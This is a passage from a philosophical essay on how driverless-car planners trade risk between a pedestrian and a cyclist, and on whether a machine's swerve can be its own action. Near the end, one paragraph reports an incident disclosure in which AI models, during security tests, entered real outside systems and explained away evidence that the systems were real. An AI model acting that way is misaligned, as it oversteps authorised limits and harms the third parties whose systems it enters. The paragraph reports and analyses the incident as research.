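The fifth principle, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk of people who helped create the danger. The planner works out which positions a road user could reach without breaking the rules, and treats a collision outside that area as partly the road user's fault. If the pedestrian had stepped out illegally and the planner halved their risk, the total would be 0.07 for braking and 0.125 for swerving. The planner would strongly favour braking, and the pedestrian would bear most of the danger. The researchers thought this might discourage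 people from stepping in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop. They also accept that software may not be able to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. The planner never discounts a person's risk completely, and it always assigns motor vehicles some responsibility because of the danger they bring to the road.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. In the 100 highest risks each planner produced, the ethical planner left its own car about as safe as the selfish one did and exposed people outside the car, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk. The injuries in the simulated crashes were weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because harm to pedestrians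 and cyclists was about the same as under the selfish one. The researchers attributed this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in the risk estimates.

The other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers did not test the responsibility principle. They gave all the other principles equal weight as an example and left the real weights to a future "social consensus". The researchers' university announced plans for tests on real streets with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

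### Ranking, learning and other people's viewpoints

In a weighted sum, a large enough benefit to one person can outweigh a harm to another. Some planners avoid this by ranking road users. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier planner that minimizes the risk to the highest-ranked road user, then to the next, and so on. If cyclists rank first, the car on the city street brakes. If pedestrians rank first, it swerves, because the pedestrian's risk is 0.03 if the car swerves and 0.12 if it brakes, and the cyclist's risk is used only to break ties.

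According to an undated post on LexBlog, Google's car used a ranking of this kind, which put avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then fixed objects. If such a car added the pedestrian's risk to the cyclist's, it would swerve, because their combined risk would be 0.10 if it swerved and 0.12 if it didn't. The extra danger to the passenger would not count. Rankings are easy to explain to the public, but a strict one allows a large increase in danger to someone lower down in exchange for a tiny reduction in danger to someone at the top.

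Li and Okhrin's own system, EthicAR, uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. During training on recorded traffic, each decision earns a reward for driving well and a risk score calculated much as in the Munich planner. Training seeks the highest reward that keeps the expected total risk score below a limit that engineers choose. It adjusts how heavily risk counts against the reward, increasing that weight whenever the total exceeds the limit. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the system replays them more often than they occur.

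EthicAR created less risk than the systems its developers compared it with, and it drove about as well. But its limit applies to an average over time, so a car could stay within it and still occasionally expose a cyclist to serious danger. The tests also avoided one of the hardest parts of city driving, predicting where pedestrians and cyclists will go. A neural network predicted the movements of other vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists the researchers used the paths those people actually took, which a car in traffic couldn't know in advance, and added some random error.

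All these methods assume that a situation has one correct set of risk figures, give or take some error. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the figures depend on whose viewpoint the planner takes. A collision can hurt one party far more than the other, and one party may know less about what is about to happen. Here the cyclist is looking ahead, does not know that the car is about to swerve, and so cannot move out of the way. If the chance of a collision from the cyclist's viewpoint were 15 per cent instead of 10, the cyclist's risk would be 0.105, and swerving would exceed the 0.10 cap, as braking does.

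Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. An "egoistic" planner minimised risk from the car's viewpoint, an "altruistic" one minimised it from the viewpoint of all other road users, and a "collective" one averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner cut every other road user's risk score by 8 to 22 per cent and raised the car's by 7 to 9 per cent. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk because it put the car itself in so much danger.

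The collective planner also behaved in some ways like a human driver. The car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily tell what it was about to do, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage, and the simulated drivers did not respond to the car. It is not yet known how well a real car could judge what a cyclist expects.

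Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences between viewpoints in both knowledge and severity. The criticism is fair on knowledge but less fair on severity, because the Munich harm formula gives very different figures for a pedestrian and the car that hits them.

### Planners that learn from human driving

An engineer can change the weight on equality in the Munich planner's code. A planner trained end to end on driving data may have no such setting. A single neural network converts camera images into steering and braking, and training adjusts the network's internal values until its output resembles what good drivers did in similar situations. If those drivers usually gave cyclists a metre and a half of space, the network will tend to do so too, although nobody specified how much weight to give a cyclist's safety.

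Tesla is the best-known company to take this approach. Its vice-president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the system in an October 2025 keynote, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as writing that "self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems". His example was whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. In his view, training on human data gives the software values "aligned with what humans value". He used a trolley-problem example again in a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*.

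Elluswamy is right that driving is full of small trade-offs and that writing a rule for each would be tedious, perhaps impossible. But driving data record what people did, which is not always what they value. Many drivers pass cyclists too closely and would not defend the habit. Drivers also meet puddles all the time but hardly ever have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist, so the data offer the least guidance on the most serious choices. In a rare emergency, the network extrapolates from situations that may resemble it only superficially. The company also still influences the system's choices, because its staff decide whose driving to copy, which recordings to leave out and which mistakes to correct.

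The network still makes the trade-off, and outsiders could try to measure it. They could run the network on simulated versions of the city street, moving the cyclist a little closer each time, and record when the car switches from swerving to braking. This would show roughly how the network weighs the danger to the cyclist against the danger to the pedestrian on that street. Since no single weight governs the network's behaviour, the result could change with the light, the road layout or the cyclist's clothing, so testers would have to check many combinations. Training a system directly on people's moral judgements is different, because the data are opinions about what drivers should do.

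### What companies have said

Other companies said little in 2025 and 2026 about how their cars weigh one person's risk against another's. In 2024 Waymo's director of product management, David Margines, spoke with Berk about the aim of reducing injury to humans. That aim doesn't specify whose injury the car should reduce when it cannot reduce everyone's.

In October 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot, and she thought it would. She also said of days when something goes badly wrong that "we don't say whether, we say when", according to *Waymo boss says people will "accept" if driverless cars kill someone*. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objected that asking whose death is acceptable distracts from building streets where nobody dies.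 Both positions concern the overall toll of a fleet of cars, so a company could take either one and use any of the cost functions described above.

Statements after particular crashes tend to focus on the last moment. Koopman compares two from 2026 in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* Waymo wrote that the child in Santa Monica "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV". Zoox, another driverless taxi company, said that a parked driver had "suddenly" opened a door in front of its car, which tried to avoid the door "but contact was unavoidable". As Koopman quotes them, neither statement mentions which other paths the planner considered or how those paths would have affected other people.

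None of these statements includes a weight, a cap or a ranking, so outsiders cannot tell whether two companies' cars would treat the same cyclist the same way.

### Does the trolley problem fit driving?

The comparison between trolley problems and automated vehicles predates driverless taxis. In 1996 Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to decide in advance whether it should ever run into pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital sooner. Engineers have been less interested in such cases. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) quotes Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, as saying that in millions of miles the company's cars had never had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother".

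Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that comparing self-driving cars to the trolley problem misleads in three ways. The person at the trolley switch has seconds to decide, while a car's designers have months, and their decision applies to every car they build. Trolley stories also leave out context, such as who has a duty to whom. Most importantly, they leave out the uncertainty of real streets. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (Davnall, 2019) points out that even Nyholm and Smids had trouble keeping probability out of their own example. They imagined a truck that would kill a car's five passengers unless the car swerved into a pedestrian, then wrote that the passengers would "likely" survive the swerve and that it would "most likely" kill the pedestrian.

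Johannes Himmelreich argues that trolley cases draw attention away from ordinary driving. A car that approaches a crosswalk with a poor view can slow down, which delays traffic, or keep its speed, which endangers anyone who steps out. A human driver makes this choice at each crosswalk, whereas a company makes it for its whole fleet. Noah Goodall likewise proposed replacing trolley problems with risk management, which applies in routine traffic as well as in emergencies. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* adds that a car makes a long sequence of linked decisions rather than a single choice at one moment. The car's speed when a pedestrian steps off the kerb already determines most of what can happen next.

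Everyday cases can be morally awkward too. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 specialists with a scenario in which a car was stuck behind a slow cyclist. Its passenger was hurrying to a meeting, the oncoming lane was empty, and a solid double line prohibited overtaking. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Twelve of the 18 were academics, so the result may not reflect what companies would do.

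Davnall goes further than the other critics and argues that a car that cannot avoid a collision should brake in a straight line. Tyres have limited grip, and turning uses some of it. To move 1.5 metres sideways within 12 metres at 50 km/h, the car needs a sideways acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared. If the tyres can supply 7 in total, that leaves less than 6 for braking. A sharp swerve also risks loss of control, which endangers people who were not in the original comparison. Davnall limits the argument to cases involving only one vehicle.

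If a possible loss of control doubled every risk in the swerving column, swerving would total 0.28 and the cyclist's risk would be 0.14. Minimising the total and protecting the worst-off would then both mean braking. With the original figures the two aims conflict, because swerving has the higher total, as Davnall's argument implies, but leaves the worst-off person safer. Calling a path "least risky" can hide a decision to add up everyone's risk, because the phrase sounds like a purely physical description.

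Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases as tests of principles, whether or not anyone expects them on the road. Making the outcomes certain lets a philosopher check what a rule implies without arguing about the odds. Suppose one path is sure to kill one person, with a severity of 1, and another is sure to give eleven people minor injuries, with a severity of 0.1 each. A rule that minimises total harm would choose the path that kills, because its total is 1.0 rather than 1.1. Most people would reject that choice, and better sensors would not change it. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan similarly told the World Economic Forum (2017) that the scenarios matter less than the principle an algorithm uses "to decide relative risk".

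Davnall doubts that anyone can settle cases with certain outcomes first and add the uncertainty later. When a city builds a stadium, for example, construction always carries some risk of death. The city has to decide how much to spend on safety, not how many lives the stadium is worth, and the spending question makes no sense without the risk. This is a good reason not to copy verdicts from trolley cases into a car, but the cases can still help find faults in a cost function, as the example of the eleven minor injuries does.

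In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends call the belief that trolley cases are especially useful for programming cars "Trolley Optimism". Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, now takes the more modest position that comparing driving to trolley cases helps even where the comparison fails, because listing the differences shows what matters in driving. The critics are right that trolley cases will teach engineers little about crosswalks, but engineers who write a cost function have to decide whether danger to several people adds up, and philosophers have used trolley cases to argue about that for decades.

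### Could a careful car avoid such choices?

Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) reports the engineer David Twohig's claim that the trolley problem is a myth because, in theory, a driverless car could never be in a situation where it was unable to prevent an accident. Twohig is a former head of Waymo's Future Automotive team and has spent almost 30 years in car design and development, according to The Intercooler's *David Twohig*.

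The city street is a simple test of the claim. At 50 km/h, the car needs about two metres more than it has to stop. At 47 km/h, it would have stopped just in time if the brakes acted at once. If they take half a second to respond, the safe speed is about 36 km/h. So far this supports Twohig, since a slightly slower car would never have faced the choice.

But pedestrians do not always step out 12 metres ahead. To stop for someone who steps out five metres ahead, a car could be travelling at no more than 30 km/h, even if it braked without delay. At two metres, the limit is 19 km/h. A car that could always stop in time would have to crawl past every occupied pavement, and no company could sell rides in it. By letting the car go faster, its makers accept that it will sometimes be unable to stop. Zoox's description of its own crash as unavoidable and Mawakana's "we say when" are hard to reconcile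 with the idea that such situations never arise.

The claim also covers only accidents the car cannot prevent. In the street example, a collision isn't certain on either path, and most likely nobody gets hurt whichever one the car takes. The planner still has to choose between more danger for the pedestrian and more danger for the cyclist.

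## Can a machine's action be its own?

An avalanche that buries a skier does not do something to the skier in the way that one person does something to another. A dog that bites a postman does act, because it wants him away from the door and bites to make him leave. The owner may muzzle the dog or have a vet put it down, but hardly anyone thinks the dog owes the postman an explanation, as a person who punched him would. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) makes a similar comparison. Tommy destroys a house, and what one should think of Tommy depends on whether he is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human. A planner that steers towards a cyclist is hard to place among these cases.

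People who say that a driverless car "decided" to swerve may be making any of three claims. They may mean that the car acted, as a dog can but an avalanche can't. They may mean that the swerve was the car's own action, which came from the car rather than merely happening through it. Or they may mean that it makes sense to blame the car. With people, some of these claims can be true when others are false. A three-year-old who hits his sister acts, and the action is his own, but he is too young to blame as one would blame an adult. If hypnotists secretly gave a woman an overwhelming desire to steal, she would act when she stole, but one might doubt that the theft was really hers. Blame normally requires both action and ownership, so if the swerve is not the car's own, the car is the wrong thing to blame, whether or not anyone else is to blame.

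### What makes behaviour an action

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. Donald Davidson built a causal theory of action on this idea. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises it, a person's reason for acting combines a belief with a "pro-attitude" (a want, a value or some other favourable attitude), and the two together make sense of the action and cause it. A human driver, for example, steers left because she wants to miss the pedestrian and believes that steering left will do it.

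The belief and the want must also cause the behaviour in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands slip. His want and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

A planner has parts that could play the roles of beliefs and wants. Its model of the street works like a set of beliefs, since it represents a pedestrian twelve metres ahead and changes when the sensors detect something new. Its predictions link actions to outcomes, such as a one-in-twenty chance of hitting the pedestrian if the car swerves. The cost function works like a want, because it ranks the outcomes and the car acts to bring about the ones that score well. The two are separable, as beliefs and wants are in people, since engineers can change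 the cost function without changing the model.

The climber example has a machine equivalent. Suppose the pedestrian's high risk score overloaded a processor, and the resulting fault jerked the wheel. The planner's representation of danger would have caused the swerve, but the planner would not have selected it. The swerve would be a malfunction, even if it happened to follow the path with the lowest score.

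Agency may vary in both kind and degree. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes it along five dimensions: pursuing goals, running without outside prompting, affecting the world directly, planning ahead and acting for reasons. The car calculates the expected results of each path before choosing one, which Dung ranks above repeating what has worked before. It also affects the world directly, moving nearly two tonnes of metal without help. But it plans only a few seconds ahead, and Dung counts planning towards agency only if the system has learned how its actions lead to outcomes, not if engineers programmed all of that in. The car may be unable to act for reasons at all, because Dung thinks this might require a system to recognise its reasons as reasons, and to endorse or reject them.

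Other accounts of agency require less. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems trained by trial and error can be minimal agents, and that those that search ahead using a model of their surroundings act for reasons, in a sense. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model the consequences of one's own possible actions. A car's planner does this several times a second when it compares braking with swerving.

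Whether a machine can act may also depend on how it learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, holds that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. Supervised learning corrects a system's outputs until they match examples, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens outputs because of their effects. On this view, a car that learned by trial and error to keep risk low could be acting when it swerved, while a car that had only learned to imitate human drivers could not, even if both took the same path at the same speed. The distinction reflects a real difference between the cars, even if the conclusion is surprising, because only the first car's training depended on how its steering affected the people around it.

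### Are wants and beliefs just a manner of speaking?

A sceptic can accept this comparison and still say that the planner has no beliefs, only numbers that people find it convenient to call beliefs. Daniel Dennett thought that the right sort of convenience was enough for something to count as having beliefs. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, as with a volcano, or what its makers built it to do, as with an alarm clock, or we can work out what it would do given certain beliefs and wants, which he called taking the intentional stance.

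Semler argues that the intentional stance shows that something has a mind when beliefs and wants explain its behaviour well. Merely being able to take the stance is too weak a test, since one can say that a volcano wants to erupt, and requiring that no other explanation exist is too strict, because neurons might in principle explain everything people do. Semler concludes that beliefs and wants do not explain the behaviour of today's language models and reinforcement learning systems well enough, because the beliefs one would have to attribute to them are too unstable and a description of how the system works usually predicts its behaviour better.

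The answer for the car seems to depend on who is explaining it. The cyclist has no access to the software, so "it has seen me and wants to get past" may be the best prediction available. An engineer with the Munich planner's code can predict much better, because a small change to one exponent can turn braking into swerving, and no ordinary description of what the planner wants would reveal that. Semler notes that the less people understand a system, the more useful it becomes to credit it with a mind. A company could therefore make its car look more like an agent by keeping the software secret.

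An engineer can describe the planner as arithmetic, but this does not settle whether its actions are its own. Semler borrows a comparison from Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who point out that a piano is a set of hammers hitting strings and still produces harmony.

Christian List supports machine agency by comparing machines with corporations. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A company can have these without any member sharing its view. Suppose three directors agree to run driverless taxis on a new route only if the road is safe and enough people want rides. One doubts the safety, another doubts the demand, and the third doubts neither. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the taxis run, although only one director thinks they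 should. List argues that we must treat such organisations as agents to make sense of them, and that electronic hardware could support agency just as social or biological hardware can.

Manuel Velasquez, the best-known critic of corporate agency, argues in Fourie's account that a corporation's actions always begin with its members, and that it has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind. The first argument is harder to make about a car because, as Hakli and Mäkelä observe in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, a group always acts through people, whereas a robot at some point starts to act without continuous human control. Nobody at the taxi company turns the wheel towards the cyclist, although somebody there signs each contract. Velasquez's second argument, about consciousness, applies to the car at least as well as to the company.

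### Agents without minds or feelings

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 to define agency without mentioning minds. They defined an agent as interactive, autonomous and adaptable, meaning that it and its surroundings affect each other, it can change its own state without an immediate prompt from outside, and it can change the rules by which its state changes. They counted any such agent as a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. One of their examples was the rescue dog, which can do a good deed without understanding goodness. But they reserved responsibility for beings with the right mental states, so in their view a harmful artificial agent should be repaired or removed rather than blamed.

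The car on the city street is clearly interactive, and it keeps updating its predictions without waiting for instructions. It is less certain that the car is adaptable, because driving software that stays fixed between company updates follows the same rules throughout a trip. Strictly, then, a car that learned on the road could be an agent, while an otherwise identical car with fixed software could not. Floridi and Sanders would add that whether the car counts as an agent depends on how much detail the observer considers. A passenger who sees only that the car handles the same junction better each month might reasonably call it adaptable.

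This definition makes agency easy to test for, but fairly simple machines meet it, such as a thermostat that learns when a family gets up. Engineers already use the word in a similar way. Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have any inner life or robust moral responsibility. So someone can agree with Floridi and Sanders that the car is an agent without conceding much to those who want to blame it. Floridi and Sanders also use "moral agent" much more broadly than is usual. The term usually covers only beings that can act on moral reasons and properly receive praise or blame.

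Deborah Johnson took a middle position in 2006, arguing that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Unlike an avalanche, a computer behaves as it does because people gave it a purpose. A landmine explodes underfoot because somebody designed it to, so it is open to moral criticism even after everyone involved in laying it has left. But the purpose comes from the designers and users, and the machine has no intentions of its own. On Johnson's view, a car's swerve into a cyclist has a moral significance that a rockslide onto the same cyclist would not, because the swerve is part of what the engineers, the company and the passenger are doing.

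Johnson's argument depends on the idea that a machine's purposes and meanings are borrowed. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends a similar idea about language models. In Keshet's example, a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, because the reading never meant anything to it. Part of Keshet's case is that language models learn mostly from text and have little contact with the things the words refer to. This does not apply to the car, whose representation of the cyclist comes from sensors pointed at the cyclist and changes as the cyclist moves. The car therefore arguably has a better claim than a chatbot to represent something in the world. But Keshet also requires the capacity to regard an action as one's own, and the car's claim to that is weaker, since a chatbot can at least produce sentences about what it did.

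Keshet also argues that randomness is not choice. If the planner found two paths with equal scores and picked one at random, the pick would be less predictable but no more the car's own.

Carissa Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that machines cannot act for moral reasons because they cannot feel, and something that cannot feel cannot value. She adapts a thought experiment about creatures physically identical to people but with no experiences. In her view, algorithms are functional moral zombies. They may do what a moral person would do, but nothing is at stake for them. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt somebody requires knowing what pain feels like. She describes a machine's "values" as at most items on a list with numbers attached, and this description fits a cost function well.

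One might object that people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to injure others. Véliz could answer that they know fear, grief and other kinds of suffering, so they are not zombies. Semler objects more broadly that moral agency does not require conscious experience. Yet Semler agrees with Véliz that existing machines are not moral agents, because they lack mental states and respond too poorly to moral reasons. Their disagreement would matter for a future car that reasoned well about morality but felt nothing, though it does not affect the cars now on the street. Véliz's argument is also only about moral agency, so even if it succeeds, a car that feels nothing might still act.

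### When an action is one's own

The word "autonomous" causes much of the confusion about ownership. Hakli and Mäkelä explain that in engineering, an autonomous vehicle is one that can perceive, learn and act without an operator. In philosophy, autonomy means self-government, which includes some control over one's own values. They quote Gerald Dworkin, who describes it as the ability to reflect on one's wants and either identify with them or change them. A driverless car is autonomous in the engineering sense, but its planner applies a cost function without reflecting on it.

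In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier describes an agent as something that things can be "up to". No person could decide which way the car went in the last half-second, which suggests that the swerve was up to the car. But people chose the weights in the car's cost function, and those weights determined the result once the sensor readings were in.

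John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a detailed account of ownership in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their view, the control that makes a person responsible depends on the "mechanism" behind an action, the process that produces it, such as deliberation or habit. The mechanism must respond to reasons. This means that if the mechanism stayed the same but there were different reasons to act otherwise, the person would recognise those reasons in a sensible pattern and sometimes act on them. Some of the reasons the person recognises must be moral ones. A thief who would have stopped on seeing a police officer responds to reasons, while someone whose compulsion would have made them carry on anyway does not.

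Responding to reasons is not enough, because somebody could secretly implant a mechanism that did so perfectly. The person must also have made the mechanism their own, which Fischer and Ravizza call taking responsibility for it. This usually happens gradually in childhood, as children come to see that their choices affect the world and to accept that other people may fairly resent or thank them for what they do. They must base this view of themselves on evidence, such as their parents' reactions and the results of their behaviour.

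The planner is surprisingly responsive to some reasons. It would swerve more readily if the cyclist were not there, and it would probably brake if there were two cyclists. Engineers can run such variations in simulation, so its responsiveness is easier to test than a person's. But it responds only to the facts its designers included. If the cyclist shouted that she was carrying a baby, a human driver might change course, but a planner that cannot represent a baby or interpret a shout would continue as before. The planner also responds to the cyclist's danger only as an increase in a score, not as a moral reason or any other kind of reason.

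The car fails the ownership condition more clearly. Its planner does represent it as the source of certain effects, since it predicts what each path will do to the people nearby. But the car cannot accept that the cyclist might fairly resent being put in danger. An engineer could add a recorded apology after every near miss, but that would not change how the car chose its path or regarded the choice. So on Fischer and Ravizza's account, the swerve is not the car's own. A machine that came to see itself, for good reasons, as a fair target of resentment might pass, whatever it was made of.

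It is also unclear whose action the swerve would be. Candidates include the car, the software version and the whole fleet, and ordinary ideas about persons give little help in choosing among them. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) imagine questioning a robot accused of a bad act. It might truthfully answer that it is an exact copy of the culprit, or that its software is now a newer version. After the dragging in San Francisco, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems, although only one had dragged anybody. The recall makes sense as a repair, but as a response to wrongdoing it would penalise 949 agents for what they might have done.

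### The argument from manipulation

Engineers can answer objections of this kind by promising to build whatever is missing. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its values and keeps the ones it finds best supported. They argue that its actions might still not be its own, because of how it came to have these capacities.

The philosopher Alfred Mele tells a story about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day at philosophy and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and, on reflection, endorses her new life. The two women are now alike in every relevant mental way, yet Mele holds that only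 Ann is autonomous. If he is right, whether an action is an agent's own depends on the agent's history as well as its current state of mind.

Mele's explanation relies on unsheddable attitudes, which a person's own psychology prevents them from getting rid of or greatly weakening. If an agent has such an attitude and did not arrange to have it, the attitude is compelled and therefore not authentically the agent's. This can be true even of an agent that had no earlier values to override. Mele imagines a devil who creates a being that has certain unsheddable values from the start.

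Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the position of the devil's creature. Learning does not change this, because a system needs an aim, such as a reward to maximise, before it can learn. Engineers supply that aim, the robot cannot discard it, and it shapes everything the robot learns. Suppose the car on the city street could examine its cost function and sincerely approve of giving the cyclist and the pedestrian equal weight. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, the swerve would still stem from aims that other people had installed, so the car would not be responsible for it. They present this as a diagnosis of why robots do not seem to be moral agents, not a proof.

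One reply is that people do not choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only a particular kind of outside influence undermines autonomy. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to doubt, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing influenced him strongly, but he could shed the values it gave him. Hakli and Mäkelä find it hard to imagine a robot doing the same.

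This answer works for ordinary values, but it is less convincing about basic drives. Most people cannot shed their aversion to pain or their attachment to their children, and they did not arrange to have either. Hakli and Mäkelä add that an attitude can be compelled even if its source is not an agent, so they cannot exempt these drives on the grounds that evolution, rather than an agent, produced them. Unless they say more, their account implies that when a mother pushes a stranger aside to reach her child, the action is not her own.

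They could reply that people have many drives, which check one another, and can use some of their values to revise others. That is true, and the mercenary probably did this. But then the important difference is whether a mind can revise itself, and a machine with many revisable aims would be like people in this respect, whoever built it. Its history would matter only as evidence of whether it could change. Similarly, if parents could select an embryo's genes so that their daughter would grow up kind, many people would still give her credit for her kindness, even though her parents had planned it.

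Beth's case may also seem so clear because the dean took away a life she had thought about and chosen. A newly built robot has no previous life to lose, so the being created by Mele's devil is a closer comparison, but intuitions about that case are much less firm.

These doubts change little for the cars now on the road. A car's planner cannot reconsider the weight it gives to a cyclist, but the company can change that weight overnight in every car it runs. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) likewise argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Their argument rests on what machines can do today and doesn't depend on the claim that being designed is a form of manipulation.

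### The car as a subordinate partner

Even if the swerve is not the car's own, the car may still have played a part in it alongside the engineers. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, treats the car as one party to a collaboration that humans lead. He starts with what a system can do and sets aside what it has in mind. A simple robot that roams a room putting objects in a bucket has basic agency, since it pursues a goal by responding to its surroundings. A system that also follows rules while pursuing its goals has principled agency, which may be subject to an authority that can step in. Responsible agency requires more, including the ability to understand criticism and respond by defending or changing one's conduct.

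A driverless car travels toward a destination and follows traffic rules under the supervision of people who can stop or reprogram it, but it cannot discuss whether it should have swerved. Nyholm compares it to a small child, who can also follow rules under supervision but cannot argue about them, although the child can do far more kinds of things.

He then asks who started the activity. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually, because the game was the child's idea. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the work, the two are acting together, even if the child does nearly all the raking. The car is like the child raking leaves, because a passenger chooses its destination, while designers and lawmakers set its aims on safety and traffic rules. Doing most of the work does not make the subordinate partner responsible. In Nyholm's example, an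 adult takes a child along to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the robbing, but the adult is responsible for having planned and supervised it.

On Nyholm's view, the car that swerves on the city street is taking part in something the passenger and the company are doing. With a supervised driving system, he would assign responsibility mainly to the human who is watching the road and can take over. With a driverless car, he would assign it to the engineers who monitor and update the car. The passenger chose where to go, and the company chose how the car would get there, but Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility between them. The same reasoning applies to an autonomous weapon. Officers set its goals and can withdraw it from use, so on this view the weapon that picks out a vehicle is not fighting on its own account.

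The account explains why it seems natural to say both that the car swerved and that somebody else should answer for it. But it stretches the idea of supervision. A parent can take hold of the rake, but nobody at the company can take the wheel in the half-second before the car reaches the cyclist, and an engineer who reads the logs the next morning can only affect later trips. "Collaboration" is also a generous term, because people who act together usually know it and adjust their plans to each other's. The planner receives a destination but no information that anyone is late for a meeting. Hakli and Mäkelä's later article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), considers whether people and robots together might form a single collective agent that could be morally responsible. Nyholm's version is more modest because all the responsible parties are human.

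Nyholm accepts that his account would not cover machines that escaped human control, and some software has recently pursued goals that people gave it by means they did not want. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, and the company at first considered the incidents mainly operational failures. In a September assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic attributed part of the conduct to the models themselves. They had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had continued with their tasks despite the harm this could do. Researchers found this by rerunning the models with altered evidence, which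 is close to Fischer and Ravizza's test for responding to reasons. One model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, while another became much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The researchers found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks, and they could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. Their findings support the claim that the conduct reflected the models' own tendencies as well as the faulty set-up. But a bad-tempered dog's conduct also reflects its own tendencies, so this does not show that the models could properly take the blame.

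A driving system could develop tendencies of this kind too. Suppose a network learned in training to squeeze past cyclists because doing so saved time, although no engineer had wanted or noticed this. If it then swerved towards the cyclist on the city street, the network's habit would explain the swerve better than the company's policy would. In that limited sense, the swerve would be more the car's own than if it had followed a rule the engineers chose. But only the people who trained the car, not the car itself, could reconsider the habit.

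## Can a machine exercise moral judgement?

Reconsidering a habit takes moral judgement, the ability to work out what is right in a particular case, including one that no rule anticipated. If machines can never have it, that might be a reason not to let them make life-and-death choices, however well they drive. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however good the technology becomes. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, while machines can only follow rules. The second concerns a machine's reasons for killing, even when it picks the right target. The first objection does not depend on the machine being a weapon, so it also applies to a car's planner.

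### Can morality be written down?

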